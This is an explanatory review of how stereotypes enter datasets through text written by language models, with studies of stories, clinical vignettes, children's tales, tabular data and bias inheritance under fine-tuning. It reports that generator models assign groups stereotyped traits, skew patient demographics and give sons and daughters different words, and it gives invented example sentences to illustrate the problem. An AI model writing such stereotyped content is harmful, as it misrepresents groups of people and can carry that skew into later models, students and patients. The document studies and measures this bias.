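# Stereotypes in Text Written by Language Models: How They Enter Datasets, and Whether Filtering and Expert Review Remove Them

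## How model-written text enters datasets, and what counts as a stereotype in it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its developers train it to do this on a very large body of text, called training data. Developers and outside researchers then test the model on evaluation data, which consists of questions, cases or tasks, and score its answers. People used to write nearly all the text in both kinds of data, but language models now write a good deal of it.

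Synthetic text is text that a model writes for use as data, and the model that writes it is called the generator. A dataset consists of items, such as stories, patient cases or test questions. Generators are trained on human writing, which contains many stereotypes, so they can reproduce those stereotypes in the data used to train or test later models.

### The ways in

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from text that programs have gathered from the web. In post-training, developers train it further on a much smaller collection that shows the behaviour they want, often as instruction examples, which pair a request with a good answer. Writing these examples by hand is slow and expensive, so developers can use a capable model to produce them in bulk.

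Similarly, in augmentation, a developer who has too few real texts to train on asks a generator for more of the same kind. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, mention that synthetic text made up more than half of the data used to tune one model to particular cultures. Sometimes a model learns from its own output, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. For the part on gender, they used 3,600 training examples and raised the generated share from zero to half.

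The same clinical vignette, a short written description of a patient, can be used to train a medical model, test one, or examine a student. Invented patients are attractive because real patient records are confidential. Models can also write exam questions for people, and a teacher or examining body can request fifty as easily as one.

Researchers also have models write benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions used to compare models. To test models that take spoken input, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, had one of Anthropic's Claude models write 200 everyday health questions and 100 requests for product advice, and had an OpenAI model screen them. *SDARE-Bench* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle stigma with 1,138 single queries and 1,388 group conversations, all written by OpenAI's and Google's models.

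Synthetic text can also enter a pretraining set without anyone deciding to use it. People publish model-written pages on the web for their own reasons, and crawlers later collect them, unlabelled. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that about 24 percent of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a model had written or revised. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. It is highest (27.5 percent) on the least-linked sites, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and lowest (11.6 percent) on the few hundred most central sites.

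These are shares of pages, not words, and they include pages that a person wrote and a model polished. Developers also select pages from a crawl before training on them, so even if a quarter of the web's pages are synthetic, the share in a training set may differ. Still, nobody can identify the synthetic pages with certainty. Visokay and colleagues had to combine two detection programs and correct statistically for the errors of both.

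### What a stereotype is

Most work on language models starts from the definition in *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), an early and much-used benchmark, which defines a stereotype as "an over-generalized belief about a particular group of people". *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025), a survey of the field, follows the usual division in social science, which separates stereotypes, which are beliefs, from prejudice, a feeling about a group, and discrimination, an act that puts its members at a disadvantage.

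A stereotype need not be hostile. Nadeem and colleagues give "Asians are good at math" as their first example. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), another survey, points out that some readers will see such a sentence as neutral or even as praise, so a dataset's labels depend partly on personal judgment. The argument for still counting it as a stereotype is that praise can also attribute traits to people because of their group, and others may then treat them in ways that bring out the expected behaviour.

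*Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) breaks a stereotype into four parts: a target group, a relation, an attribute, and the community in which people hold the belief. Because the community is one of the parts, the same sentence can be a stereotype in one country but not in another. For example, a claim about which body shape women prefer may be common only in some countries.

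Three kinds of statement look like stereotypes but are not. A demographic statistic describes how common a trait is in a population, for example that most nurses in a given country are women. A biological fact describes the body, for example that iron deficiency is more common in women who menstruate than in men. A neutral description mentions a group without drawing any conclusion from it, as in "the patient is a 58-year-old nurse". Shejole and Bhattacharyya classify both factual and plainly false statements as "information", because anyone can check them and they do not over-generalise. On this view, being false is not enough to make a statement about a group a stereotype.

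A generalization can be true of a group and still be a stereotype when a writer uses it to decide what an individual member is like. "Most nurses are women" is a statistic, but a writer who makes every nurse in a story gentle, female and glad to stay late is assigning traits to each character based on their occupation. Ambilduke and colleagues reserve the term "stereotypical bias" for harmful cases, where someone makes an unwarranted inference about a person's character, abilities, preferences or social role.

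### A line the older datasets did not draw

The way people labeled the datasets blurred distinctions that look clear in theory. For StereoSet, crowdworkers in the United States wrote a context and three continuations, one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical (against expectation) and one unrelated. Five other workers then sorted the continuations, and Nadeem and colleagues kept an item if at least three agreed with the labels. About 83 percent of the items passed. This procedure establishes that several people call the same sentence a stereotype, but it does not tell them how to label a true statement about a group.

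In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined samples from StereoSet and three similar benchmarks. They judged only 6 percent of the sampled single-sentence tests in StereoSet free of flaws, and none of the two-sentence ones. Disregarding basic errors of wording and consistency raises those figures only to 10 and 9 percent. One StereoSet item gives the context that Afghanistan shares a border with Pakistan and treats "Most people there are Muslim" as the stereotypical continuation, although it is a demographic fact. By StereoSet's standard, an ideal model prefers the stereotypical continuation exactly half the time, so a model that leans towards a true statement like this one counts as biased.

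The problem persisted after the critique because later datasets built on the earlier ones. Spoken StereoSet, for example, adapts the format to speech. *Speak Your Mind* (2025), a study of bias in speech models, describes a format in which a synthetic voice speaks the context, three written continuations follow, and only the voice reveals the speaker's gender or age. The dataset's makers added another round of human checking, but they asked the checkers whether a continuation showed "any" stereotype about the speaker, without settling what counts as one.

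Ambilduke and colleagues re-reviewed this dataset in 2026 using explicit rules. An item counted as a stereotype if a continuation gave the speaker a socially constructed trait, ability, preference or role solely because of perceived age or gender. It did not count if the link rested on biological ageing, physiology, a legal distinction such as retirement age, or something the speaker had explicitly stated. Two of the researchers reviewed the 106 age items and kept 67. Four reviewed the 489 gender items, two of them then reviewed every item again, and 242 remained.

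Some of the rejected items show how hard it is to decide what counts as a stereotype. In one, a child's voice says the playground was crowded, and the supposedly stereotypical continuation has the child enjoying the pirate ship with its slides. The reviewers judged this a reasonable and harmless guess about children. In another, a woman's voice says she has to stop and repair something by the roadside, and continues, "People might assume I can't handle car troubles on my own." She is reporting a stereotype, not expressing one. In a third, an 80-year-old woman sorts old love letters with her grandchildren, and it is unclear whether the item concerns women or old people.

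The reviewers also removed clumsy continuations, violent ones, and items that worked for only one gender, so the cuts don't show that half the dataset was not about stereotypes. The new rules are also open to argument. They list the assumption that older people are unhealthy as a stereotype but exempt anything based on biological ageing. Illness does become more common with age, so two careful readers could classify the same sentence about an old man's eyesight differently. The researchers resolved their disagreements, on 14 age items and 64 gender items, through discussion, and they concede that a small group working from shared guidelines may share blind spots.

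In *StereoTales*, a study of stories by 23 models, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) left it to 247 people in the United Kingdom to judge what counts as a stereotype. They asked two separate questions about each link between a group and a trait: does it reinforce a harmful stereotype, and is it frequent in real-world data? Separating the questions seems right, since a link can be common and still do harm when a writer applies it to everyone in the group. But the panel judged by British standards, and Le Jeune and colleagues expect it to miss some stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise at once.

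### Stated, implied, or spread over many items

Stereotypes also differ in how openly they appear, and this determines which people or tools can find them. An invented set of clinical vignettes illustrates each form below.

A stated stereotype is one that a reader can point to in the text, as in "Like most immigrants, Mr Petrov does not take appointments seriously."

An implied stereotype leaves the generalisation to the reader, as in "Mr Petrov, who still has a heavy accent, had missed two appointments, and the nurse was not surprised." It relies on cues, which are words or details that signal a group or invite a stereotyped inference. Here the name and accent signal that Mr Petrov is an immigrant, and the nurse's lack of surprise invites the inference. Jobs, habits, foods and neighbourhoods can also be cues. Names are the most common cue and also the least reliable. Li and colleagues could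 bring culture and gender into a generated biography by asking for one about a person named João, but Blodgett and colleagues object that benchmark writers use names as stand-ins for racial groups without testing whether the names signal those groups.

The third form is a dataset-level pattern, a link between a group and a trait that shows only when someone counts many items together. One vignette reads: "Mr Petrov, who moved here in 2015, missed his follow-up appointment and returned with a worse cough." Patients do miss appointments, and no reasonable reader would strike the sentence out. But suppose the set holds 1,000 vignettes, 100 of them about immigrants, and that a missed appointment occurs in 30 of those 100 and in only 100 of the whole 1,000. Le Jeune and colleagues measure such a link by its lift, the frequency of the trait within the group divided by its frequency overall:

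Lift(group, trait) = P(trait | group) / P(trait) = 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

They keep a link if the lift is at least 2 and a statistical test shows that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The count does not establish whether the link is a stereotype. In their stories, the method finds a plausible link between farm work and rural life and a debatable one between manual trades and men. Whether such a link is a statistic or a stereotype is again open to argument, and here there is no single sentence to examine.

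### From prompt to release

Projects that deliberately produce synthetic text tend to follow the same sequence. Somebody writes a prompt, which gives the generator its instructions, and the generator writes the items. An automated filter removes some of them, experts review all or part of what is left, and the project releases the dataset. Fong and colleagues followed these steps for SDARE-Bench, but they wanted stigma in many of their items and filtered out only open abuse and poor quality.

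Fong and colleagues refined their prompts with an anthropologist and a psychologist until trial outputs looked plausible. In these trials, the models produced mild forms of stigma, such as discomfort, more often than severe ones, such as fear. The researchers therefore chose the labels at random with equal probability and wrote them into the plan for each item. Smaller models drafted these plans, which set the scene, the stigmatised trait and the speakers' roles, and larger models turned them into text.

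Five programs that detect harmful content first screened the items, and any item flagged by at least one of them was removed, 67 in all. Two psychologists then scored 100 items against a written rubric. Their scores were used mainly to choose a model judge, a language model that scores items in place of a person. On a scale from 0 to 2, the better of two candidate judges differed from the psychologists by 0.27 points on average, while the psychologists differed from each other by 0.15. That judge scored every item, and score thresholds removed another 120.

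The experts read 100 items, and the finished benchmark contains 2,526. "Expert review" in a dataset's description can mean that a specialist read every text, or that specialists read a sample and a model extended their judgement to the rest. The order of the steps also varies. Here, a second round of automatic filtering followed the expert review. Model-written web pages get none of these checks before they enter a crawl. Whoever collects them has the text but not the prompt that produced it, and often can't tell that a model wrote it.

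## The stereotypes that language models write

Researchers measure stereotypes in a model's output in two main ways. They ask the model questions that have a right answer, or they let it write freely many times and count what it writes. The two methods give very different results for the same models.

In BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of bias, a model might read that a grandfather and his grandson were trying to book a taxi by phone, and then be asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7 percent on BBQ. But when Le Jeune and colleagues had the same model write stories for StereoTales, they found 38 associations in the stories that a panel of people judged to be harmful stereotypes.

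One likely reason is that a BBQ question always offers a safe answer, while the writer of a story has to give the character a job, a home and a past. A stereotype in these choices may show only as a pattern across the whole dataset. A good score on short tests is therefore weak evidence about longer writing. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lum and colleagues, which found that standard bias scores had no significant correlation with bias in realistic tasks such as writing bedtime stories.

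### How StereoTales counts

Le Jeune and colleagues built their prompts from 36 situations, such as going to a job interview, playing chess or robbing a grocery store, and 79 descriptions of a main character. Each description specifies one of 19 attributes, for example that the character is an immigrant, is widowed or has a high income, and leaves the other 18 unspecified. Each model wrote one story of about 200 words for every combination of situation and description, or 2,844 stories per language. Across ten languages, the 23 models wrote about 650,000 stories. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand.

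The prompt also tells the model to reveal many details about the character's background, and gives ethnicity, religion, politics and housing as examples. Few people who want a story would ask for so much background. The counts therefore show how a model fills in a character's background when told to, and they probably overstate how often such details appear in stories written for ordinary requests.

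Three small models from OpenAI and Google then read each story and fill in a form with the character's age, religion, income and so on. Each entry is the majority answer, or "unknown" if all three disagree or the story gives no evidence. To check the entries, Le Jeune and colleagues filled in the form themselves for 30 stories. The models' entries matched theirs 87 percent of the time and contradicted them 5 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the models' entry was "unknown" but the researchers had found a clue. They checked only English and French stories, so the error rate in Hindi or Arabic could be higher.

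The statistical analysis has two stages. The first tests whether two attributes, such as gender and field of work, are related in a model's stories, and drops the pair if the relation is weak or could easily be chance. The second tests links between a particular group specified in the prompt, such as "woman", and a particular trait the model adds, such as "administrative support". It keeps a link that remains significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons and has a lift of at least 2. Lift is the trait's frequency within the group divided by its frequency overall.

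Suppose the researchers take all of one model's stories in which the prompt fixed the character's gender. There are 360 about women, 360 about men and 360 about non-binary people, or 1,080 in total. Suppose also (the following counts are invented) that the character works in administrative support in 54 of the stories about women, 10 of those about men and 8 of those about non-binary people, which makes 72. Then:

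P(administrative support | woman) = 54 / 360 = 0.15

P(administrative support) = 72 / 1,080 ≈ 0.067

Lift = 0.15 / 0.067 ≈ 2.25

The link passes the threshold of 2. That threshold is demanding, because with three groups of equal size the lift could not exceed 3 even if every administrative worker were a woman. It also excludes any trait that is already common. If 60 percent of all characters had low incomes, the lift for immigrants would be only 1.67 even if every immigrant had a low income, and the link would be dropped. The method therefore probably misses some strong stereotypes.

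### What the stories contain

The procedure left 1,580 different associations. About eight members of the British panel rated each one on a five-point scale, and Le Jeune and colleagues call an association harmful if its median rating is at least 4. By that standard, 15 percent are harmful. Each model produced around 200 harmless associations and between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful ones.

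All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts at least twice as often as characters in general. Nine gave Jewish characters jobs in business, finance or law at least twice as often, and twelve made characters who work in those fields disproportionately Jewish. About a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half the models, which suggests a common source, most likely the web text that all the models learn from.

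Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models that people prefer in blind comparisons of chatbots had a slightly larger number of harmful associations. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the strongest available in early 2026.

The figure of 15 percent depends on who does the rating. The associations that the panel judged most harmful include farm workers who cannot read, which most readers would recognise as a stereotype, but also childless city dwellers and people in poor health who have a disability. Each association had only about eight raters, so a couple of unusual votes can change the result. For about half of the 50 associations rated most harmful, most raters also believed that the pattern is common in real life.

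#### Differences between languages

About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, models portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. Illiterate villagers appeared almost only in languages that the models associate with developing countries. A few associations appeared in all ten languages, including those linking women with administrative support and poverty with disability. Testing a model only in English would therefore miss many of the stereotypes it writes in other languages. Researchers are starting to build datasets for comparing stereotypes across languages, such as *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a collection of about 350,000 generated children's stories in eight languages.

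Le Jeune and colleagues argue that a model reproduces the prejudices of the society associated with the language it writes in, so its stories become harsher towards that society's minorities. Their tests only partly support this. Before running them, they listed the minorities they expected the stories to treat more harshly in each language. Of the 26 comparisons with enough data, seven showed the predicted increase in harshness, including those for Latin Americans in English, sub-Saharan Africans in French and Italian, and people from the Middle East in Dutch. Fifteen showed no clear difference, and four showed a decrease.

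Three of those four reversals concern Christians, who are a minority among speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Hindi but had fewer harmful associations in those languages than in the European ones. These reversals seem to arise because the harmful traits, mainly illiteracy and little schooling, are associated with poor immigrants who happen to be Christian. In the English stories, 78 percent of Christian characters have low incomes and 46 percent come from South or Central America. Lift alone cannot show whether a link between two attributes reflects a stereotype about a third.

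#### Models as judges of harm

Le Jeune and colleagues also put the panel's questions to the 23 models. On average, the models ranked the associations in roughly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.62 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). But they underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, marital status, politics, education, city or country life, employment, income, religion and immigration, and slightly overrated the harm of those about gender and transgender status.

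These gaps are small, at most about a third of a point on the five-point scale, and a panel from another country might have produced different ones. But they matter because education, employment and income are also among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the models' own stories. A model asked to check its own writing for stereotypes is likely to be too lenient in the areas where it produces most of them.

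#### Asking for fewer stereotypes

To test whether a developer could simply ask the model not to stereotype, Le Jeune and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt on a further set of 3,555 prompts. The neutral version had no instruction about fairness. The positive version asked for a story "with a focus on fairness and objectivity". The negative version told the model to keep its story unbiased and not to "propagate or rely on stereotypes".

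The positive version made no measurable difference. The negative one clearly reduced the total number of associations, from 393 to 327. Harmful associations fell from 94 to 81, but this drop was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Thirty harmful associations disappeared, and 17 appeared that the neutral prompt had not produced. An explicit ban may help a little, but most of the harmful associations remained.

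### Patients in clinical vignettes

Clinical vignettes are a good place to measure how far a language model's writing departs from reality, because public health researchers have estimated, at least roughly, who gets different diseases, whereas stories have no correct distribution of characters.

In a study published in January 2024, Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 write patient cases for 18 conditions and compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, two "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They ran each of ten wordings of the request 100 times per condition and model, which produced 36,000 cases.

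Their measure, misrepresentation, is a group's share of the generated patients minus its share of real patients. If 60 percent of the generated HIV patients are Black and 40 percent of real HIV patients are, misrepresentation is +20 percentage points. The table gives the median over the 18 conditions, with the lowest and highest values in parentheses.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
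| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Female | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

Docking and colleagues treat a gap of more than 20 points as significant. At least one racial group had a gap that large in 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and in 16 with DeepSeek-R1. Gender gaps were that large in 10 conditions with o3-mini and 12 with DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4 had shown significant gaps in 12 conditions for race and 12 for gender, and its median for Black patients was only +15.

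The reasoning models were therefore no better overall than GPT-4, and on race they look worse. The comparison is loose, because Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier publication instead of running the model again. Their prompts also mentioned the United States, which should have brought the results closer to the American figures. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other two models from early 2025, so these results don't establish how current models behave.

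#### Typical cases and representative samples

Docking and colleagues also suggest that a model asked for one patient may write a typical case, without being told that the vignette is one of a thousand. If 60 percent of people with a disease are women, a model that always picks the most likely patient will describe a woman in all 1,000 vignettes, although each choice is reasonable. This explanation fits the gender results well, since both models consistently exaggerated whichever gender was already in the majority.

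It fits the results for race less well. Suppose a condition is twice as common among Black people as among white people, in a country where white people outnumber Black people by five to one. White patients still outnumber Black patients by five to two, so a patient is more likely to be white. A model that keeps writing Black patients treats the group at higher risk as the group with the most cases. Docking and colleagues saw signs of this when they read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 vignettes. The reasoning based the choice of patient on a disease being "more prevalent in" some group, and never included actual proportions. They suspect that such reasoning may strengthen the stereotype, although 20 vignettes are too few to establish that.

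Repeating the typical case throughout a dataset of a thousand cases is a serious flaw, although one typical case may be just what a teacher wants for a textbook example. Students who learn from such a dataset, or models trained on it, may come to associate a disease with one group and miss it in others.

### Stories for children

In August 2026 the press reported that AI models "practically erase" female characters from children's stories (Nield, 2026, *'Virtually Absent'*). The reports were based on *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), a conference paper from June. Finkley and colleagues gave six models the start of a tale in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three sentences on what happened when it arrived. They didn't ask for children's stories, so the headline is a little imprecise. They varied the animal (a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse,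 pig or rabbit) and the destination, collected 23,800 replies, and sorted them by the pronouns used for the animal.

In an earlier survey, 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, completed nearly the same sentence, always with a river as the destination. The fairest comparison for their answers is therefore with the models' river stories.

| Writer | "It", "they" or no pronoun (%) | Masculine (%) | Feminine (%) |
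|---|---|---|---|
| People, river only | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 |
| Six models, river only | 65.6 | 31.6 | 2.8 |
| Six models, all settings | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 3, all settings | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1, all settings | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 |

In stories set on the river, the models wrote fewer male animals than people did, and far fewer female ones. About 92 percent of the models' gendered animals were male, compared with 75 percent in the human stories. Across all settings, the models' figure was 95 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the most female animals of any model, but they appeared in only 3.8 percent of its stories. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote a higher share of male animals than the older GPT-4o.

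Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models to avoid gender in ambiguous cases, and that neutral characters have replaced female ones as a result. They acknowledge that outsiders can only guess at how companies train their models. Their figures only partly support the idea. If it were right, the most neutral models should write the fewest female animals. Mistral Medium fits, with 72 percent neutral stories and 0.2 percent female animals. But OLMo 3, the most neutral model, has the second-highest share of female animals, and the two least neutral models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, have fewer than most. A strong tendency to write "he" whenever a pronoun is needed would explain the results at least as well.

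The comparison with people also suggests that models do more than copy human habits. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with a different experiment, in which people and two models, GPT-4o mini and a small Llama 3.2, gave their associations with the same material. The models answered as members of particular groups. People's answers varied so much that knowing someone's group barely helped to predict them. The models' stereotypes differed from the human ones in strength, structure and content. Both models are small and old, so newer ones may behave differently.

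Muthukumarana and colleagues asked language models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, varying the narrator, the family's country of origin, and whether the listener was a daughter or a son. They kept 62,873 stories by 16 models and used existing dictionaries to count words of agency (acting and achieving) and communion (warmth and relationships). Stories for sons had 8.5 percent more agency words and 6.7 percent fewer communion words than stories for daughters. They also had 19 percent more words for assertiveness and 14 percent fewer words for sociability.

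These shifts are too small for a parent to notice in any one story. In 150 words, a son gets on average 0.4 more agency words and 0.5 fewer communion words than a daughter. But the balance between the two kinds of words shifted in the same direction in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, most strongly in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one of the 15, the shift was too small to be certain.

Word counts are also a rough guide to what a story conveys. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, each with one story for a daughter and one for a son. Their impressions of warmth correlated fairly well with the counts of communion words (0.67). For agency the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that models choose different words for sons and daughters, but weaker evidence that they give sons more active roles.

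This study, from November 2026, is the most recent one here, but most of the models that wrote its stories are small open models. The others include GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Muthukumarana and colleagues used the newest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, only to judge the 50 pairs, and its scores agreed poorly with those of the human readers.

### Skewed examples in the prompt

The prompts discussed so far contained no examples, and the skew came from the model itself. Developers often include some real items in the prompt as examples. If those items are skewed, the output will be too.

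Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, measured this with tables, in which each row describes a person by race, gender, income and other fields. They gave four open models between 20 and 80 example rows, altered a known share of them, and had the model generate 5,000 new rows for each setting. They think of the result as a mixture. In simplified form:

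share in the output ≈ (1 − α) × the model's default share + α × share in the examples

The weight α, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the examples influence the output. Suppose 10 percent of the people a model writes about without examples are Black, 60 percent of the people in the examples are Black, and α is 0.7. Then about 45 percent of the people in the output will be Black. These numbers are invented, and Recasens and colleagues use the formula as a way of thinking and do not estimate α. Their measurements agree with it. As they raised the share of Black people in the examples, the share in the output rose in a nearly straight line in all four models. The output also followed the examples more closely when the prompt contained more of them.

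When the examples represent the real population well, adding more of them pulls the model away from its own defaults and makes the data more realistic. But a developer with only 80 records, perhaps from a single hospital, often can't tell whether they are representative. The models in the experiment were fairly small, and table rows are simpler than prose, so the size of the effect may differ in written vignettes or stories.

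The models also reproduced links between fields, such as gender and income. In another experiment, Recasens and colleagues told the model to generate equal numbers of men and women, and changed only how many of the women in the examples had high incomes. As that number rose, so did the share of high earners among the generated women, while the share among the generated men stayed near one half. Counting the men and women would not have revealed this link, because their numbers were equal.

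They then made the skew harder to detect. In the examples, they raised the incomes of Black women and white men and lowered those of white women and Black men, so that the changes offset each other within each gender and each race. Granite 8B, the model they tested, reproduced this pattern too, and more strongly with more examples. The skew shows up only when the four groups are counted separately, not when women are compared with men or Black people with white people.

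## What training on stereotyped text does to a model

A model trained on a generator's text can take over the generator's biases, and sometimes strengthen them. Li and colleagues call this bias inheritance. Their study, published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, varies the bias ratio, which is the share of synthetic text in the training set:

γ = |synthetic data| / |all data|

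Li and colleagues tested training sets in which the synthetic share, γ, was 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent. With 3,600 training examples, a γ of 0.05 means 180 synthetic examples and a γ of 0.5 means 1,800. They kept the total fixed, so adding synthetic examples meant removing real ones, and some of the effects may come from having fewer real examples.

### The design of the experiment

The main model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the synthetic text itself. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the mixture, training the finished model further on a small dataset. For gender, the real examples came from Bias in Bios, a collection of web biographies labelled with gender and profession. For culture, the real examples came from international opinion surveys, and the synthetic examples were the model's own answers when it played a person of Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture.

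Six types of prompt introduced the bias. Contextual prompts described one person, such as a female professor. Contrastive prompts presented two people who worked in the same place and asked for a biography of the "outstanding" one. Each kind came in three versions, which mentioned one trait, several traits (age, gender and culture), or only a name. For gender, there was also a neutral prompt, which asked for a 100-word biography of, say, a nurse.

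Li and colleagues count every synthetic example as biased because of how they produced it. Their bias ratio therefore measures how much of the training set came from these prompts, not how many stereotypes the text contains. A fair biography of a female dentist raises the ratio as much as a stereotyped one.

After training, the model performed ten tasks. Three concerned gender: naming the profession in 1,800 real biographies, recommending salaries, and choosing whom to hire from eight equally qualified candidates who differed only in name. The other seven concerned culture. In six, the model had to detect things like hate speech, spam or insults, and in the seventh it wrote stories.

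### Results for gender

With every type of prompt, the model became better at naming professions from men's biographies and worse at naming them from women's. The changes are small, with accuracy in the published graphs staying between about 80 and 82 percent for men and between about 84.5 and 87 percent for women. The model was more accurate on women's biographies throughout, so the gap in accuracy shrank, although Li and colleagues describe the result as a widening gap between a majority and a minority. The experiment is good evidence that the synthetic text hurt performance on women's biographies, and statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the model ended up serving women worse than men on this task.

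The salary results fit the usual idea of a widening gap better. Recommended pay rose for both sexes after training, but more for men. Depending on the prompt and the ratio, men's average pay was roughly $115,000 to $135,000 and women's roughly $100,000 to $115,000. The gap widened with every type of prompt except the contrastive one that used only names.

In the hiring task, the model chose candidates with Spanish names more often after training and candidates with Arabic names less often, even though the training was about gender. Spanish men gained more than Spanish women. The effect of the amount of synthetic text is less clear. The first version of the study, *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports the clearest difference between Spanish men and women at ratios of 20 and 50 percent, while the published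 version reports it at 5 and 10 percent. The hiring results are therefore weak evidence that harm grows in proportion to the amount of synthetic text.

### Results for culture

Li and colleagues divided the detection tasks into those directly related to bias, such as spotting misogyny or insults, and those indirectly related, such as spotting spam or vulgar language. With synthetic text at ratios of 10 and 20 percent, performance on the indirect tasks generally improved in all four cultures, and for Spanish it improved even at 50 percent. Performance on the direct tasks fell even at low ratios and kept falling as the ratio rose. Both changes were at most a few points on a 100-point scale.

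Li and colleagues suggest that the extra text helped the model generalise, while the bias in it made the model worse at recognising bias. This is plausible, but their division of the tasks into direct and indirect is debatable. They class a Spanish dataset built to identify misogyny as indirect but a Portuguese one with the same purpose as direct. Another dataset in the indirect group covers hate speech against immigrants and women. The two groups also contain different datasets for each language, so differences between the datasets could explain some of the contrast.

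The effect of training on the stories also varied by culture. After training, stories about characters with Spanish names contained a smaller share of negative adjectives at every ratio, while stories about characters with Arabic names contained a larger share at ratios of 20 and 50 percent.

### Models that moved in favour of women

Li and colleagues repeated the gender experiment on a larger scale with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They collected 89,600 real biographies from seven professions, with equal numbers of men and women, and replaced half of them with synthetic ones. This time the average recommended salary rose for women and fell for men. The share of men among hired candidates also fell with every type of prompt.

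They suspect that OpenAI's post-training, which teaches a model to be fair and inclusive, had already made it favour women, and that the model's own text then reinforced the preference. Outsiders can't confirm this explanation, but the hiring figures fit it, because GPT-4o-mini chose women about three times out of four even before the experiment.

Further tests used a ratio of 50 percent. Four models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), behaved like Llama. Men's recommended salaries rose more than women's, and fewer women were hired. The pay gap generally grew with model size. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 moved the other way on both tasks. Synthetic text seems to push many models further in a direction they already lean, which can differ even between models of similar size, so a developer can't assume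 it will push a model towards the traditional stereotype.

### Three explanations

Li and colleagues offer three reasons for these effects, all of them forms of mismatch.

One possible explanation is a mismatch of values. When Llama answered survey questions as a member of a given culture, its answers often differed from real people's, more so for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish. Training on such answers teaches the model false things about what people believe. This fits the stories, which became more negative for Arabic names and less negative for Spanish ones. It doesn't explain why performance on the direct detection tasks got worse for all four cultures, and four cultures are too few to establish a pattern.

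Another possible explanation is an imbalance between groups in the generated text. Given the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including software engineering but not architecture. But this imbalance fits the results poorly. More examples about women should, if anything, have improved the model's accuracy on women's biographies, yet that accuracy fell. Accuracy also fell with the prompts that specified the person's gender, so the imbalance cannot be the whole explanation.

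The last explanation is a general difference between synthetic and real text. Li and colleagues compared embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text, and found that the synthetic and real examples usually formed separate clusters. The evidence that the two differ is strong, but the difference may have little to do with stereotypes, since every synthetic biography had the same target length and probably a similar style. The difference also gives no way to predict which group will lose. Li and colleagues designed one remedy for each explanation, and all three helped on some tasks but not others, so the results don't clearly favor any one explanation.

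### Why repetition can strengthen a skew

Li and colleagues also trained Llama for five rounds, with half the data in each round synthetic. Recommended pay rose for men and fell for women, but the changes were modest. Men's average stayed between about $121,000 and $125,000 and women's between about $102,000 and $104,000, so most of the gap was there from the first round. The model also chose fewer and fewer candidates with Arabic names, and its accuracy on biographies eventually declined for both sexes.

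Researchers studied such loops before chatbots became common. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine a program that labels photographs of female health workers. Two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A program that always gives the most likely answer will label every woman a nurse. If people post these labels online and a developer trains the next program on them, the share of nurses in the data rises above two thirds. A program that instead answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time makes many mistakes but leaves the share unchanged.

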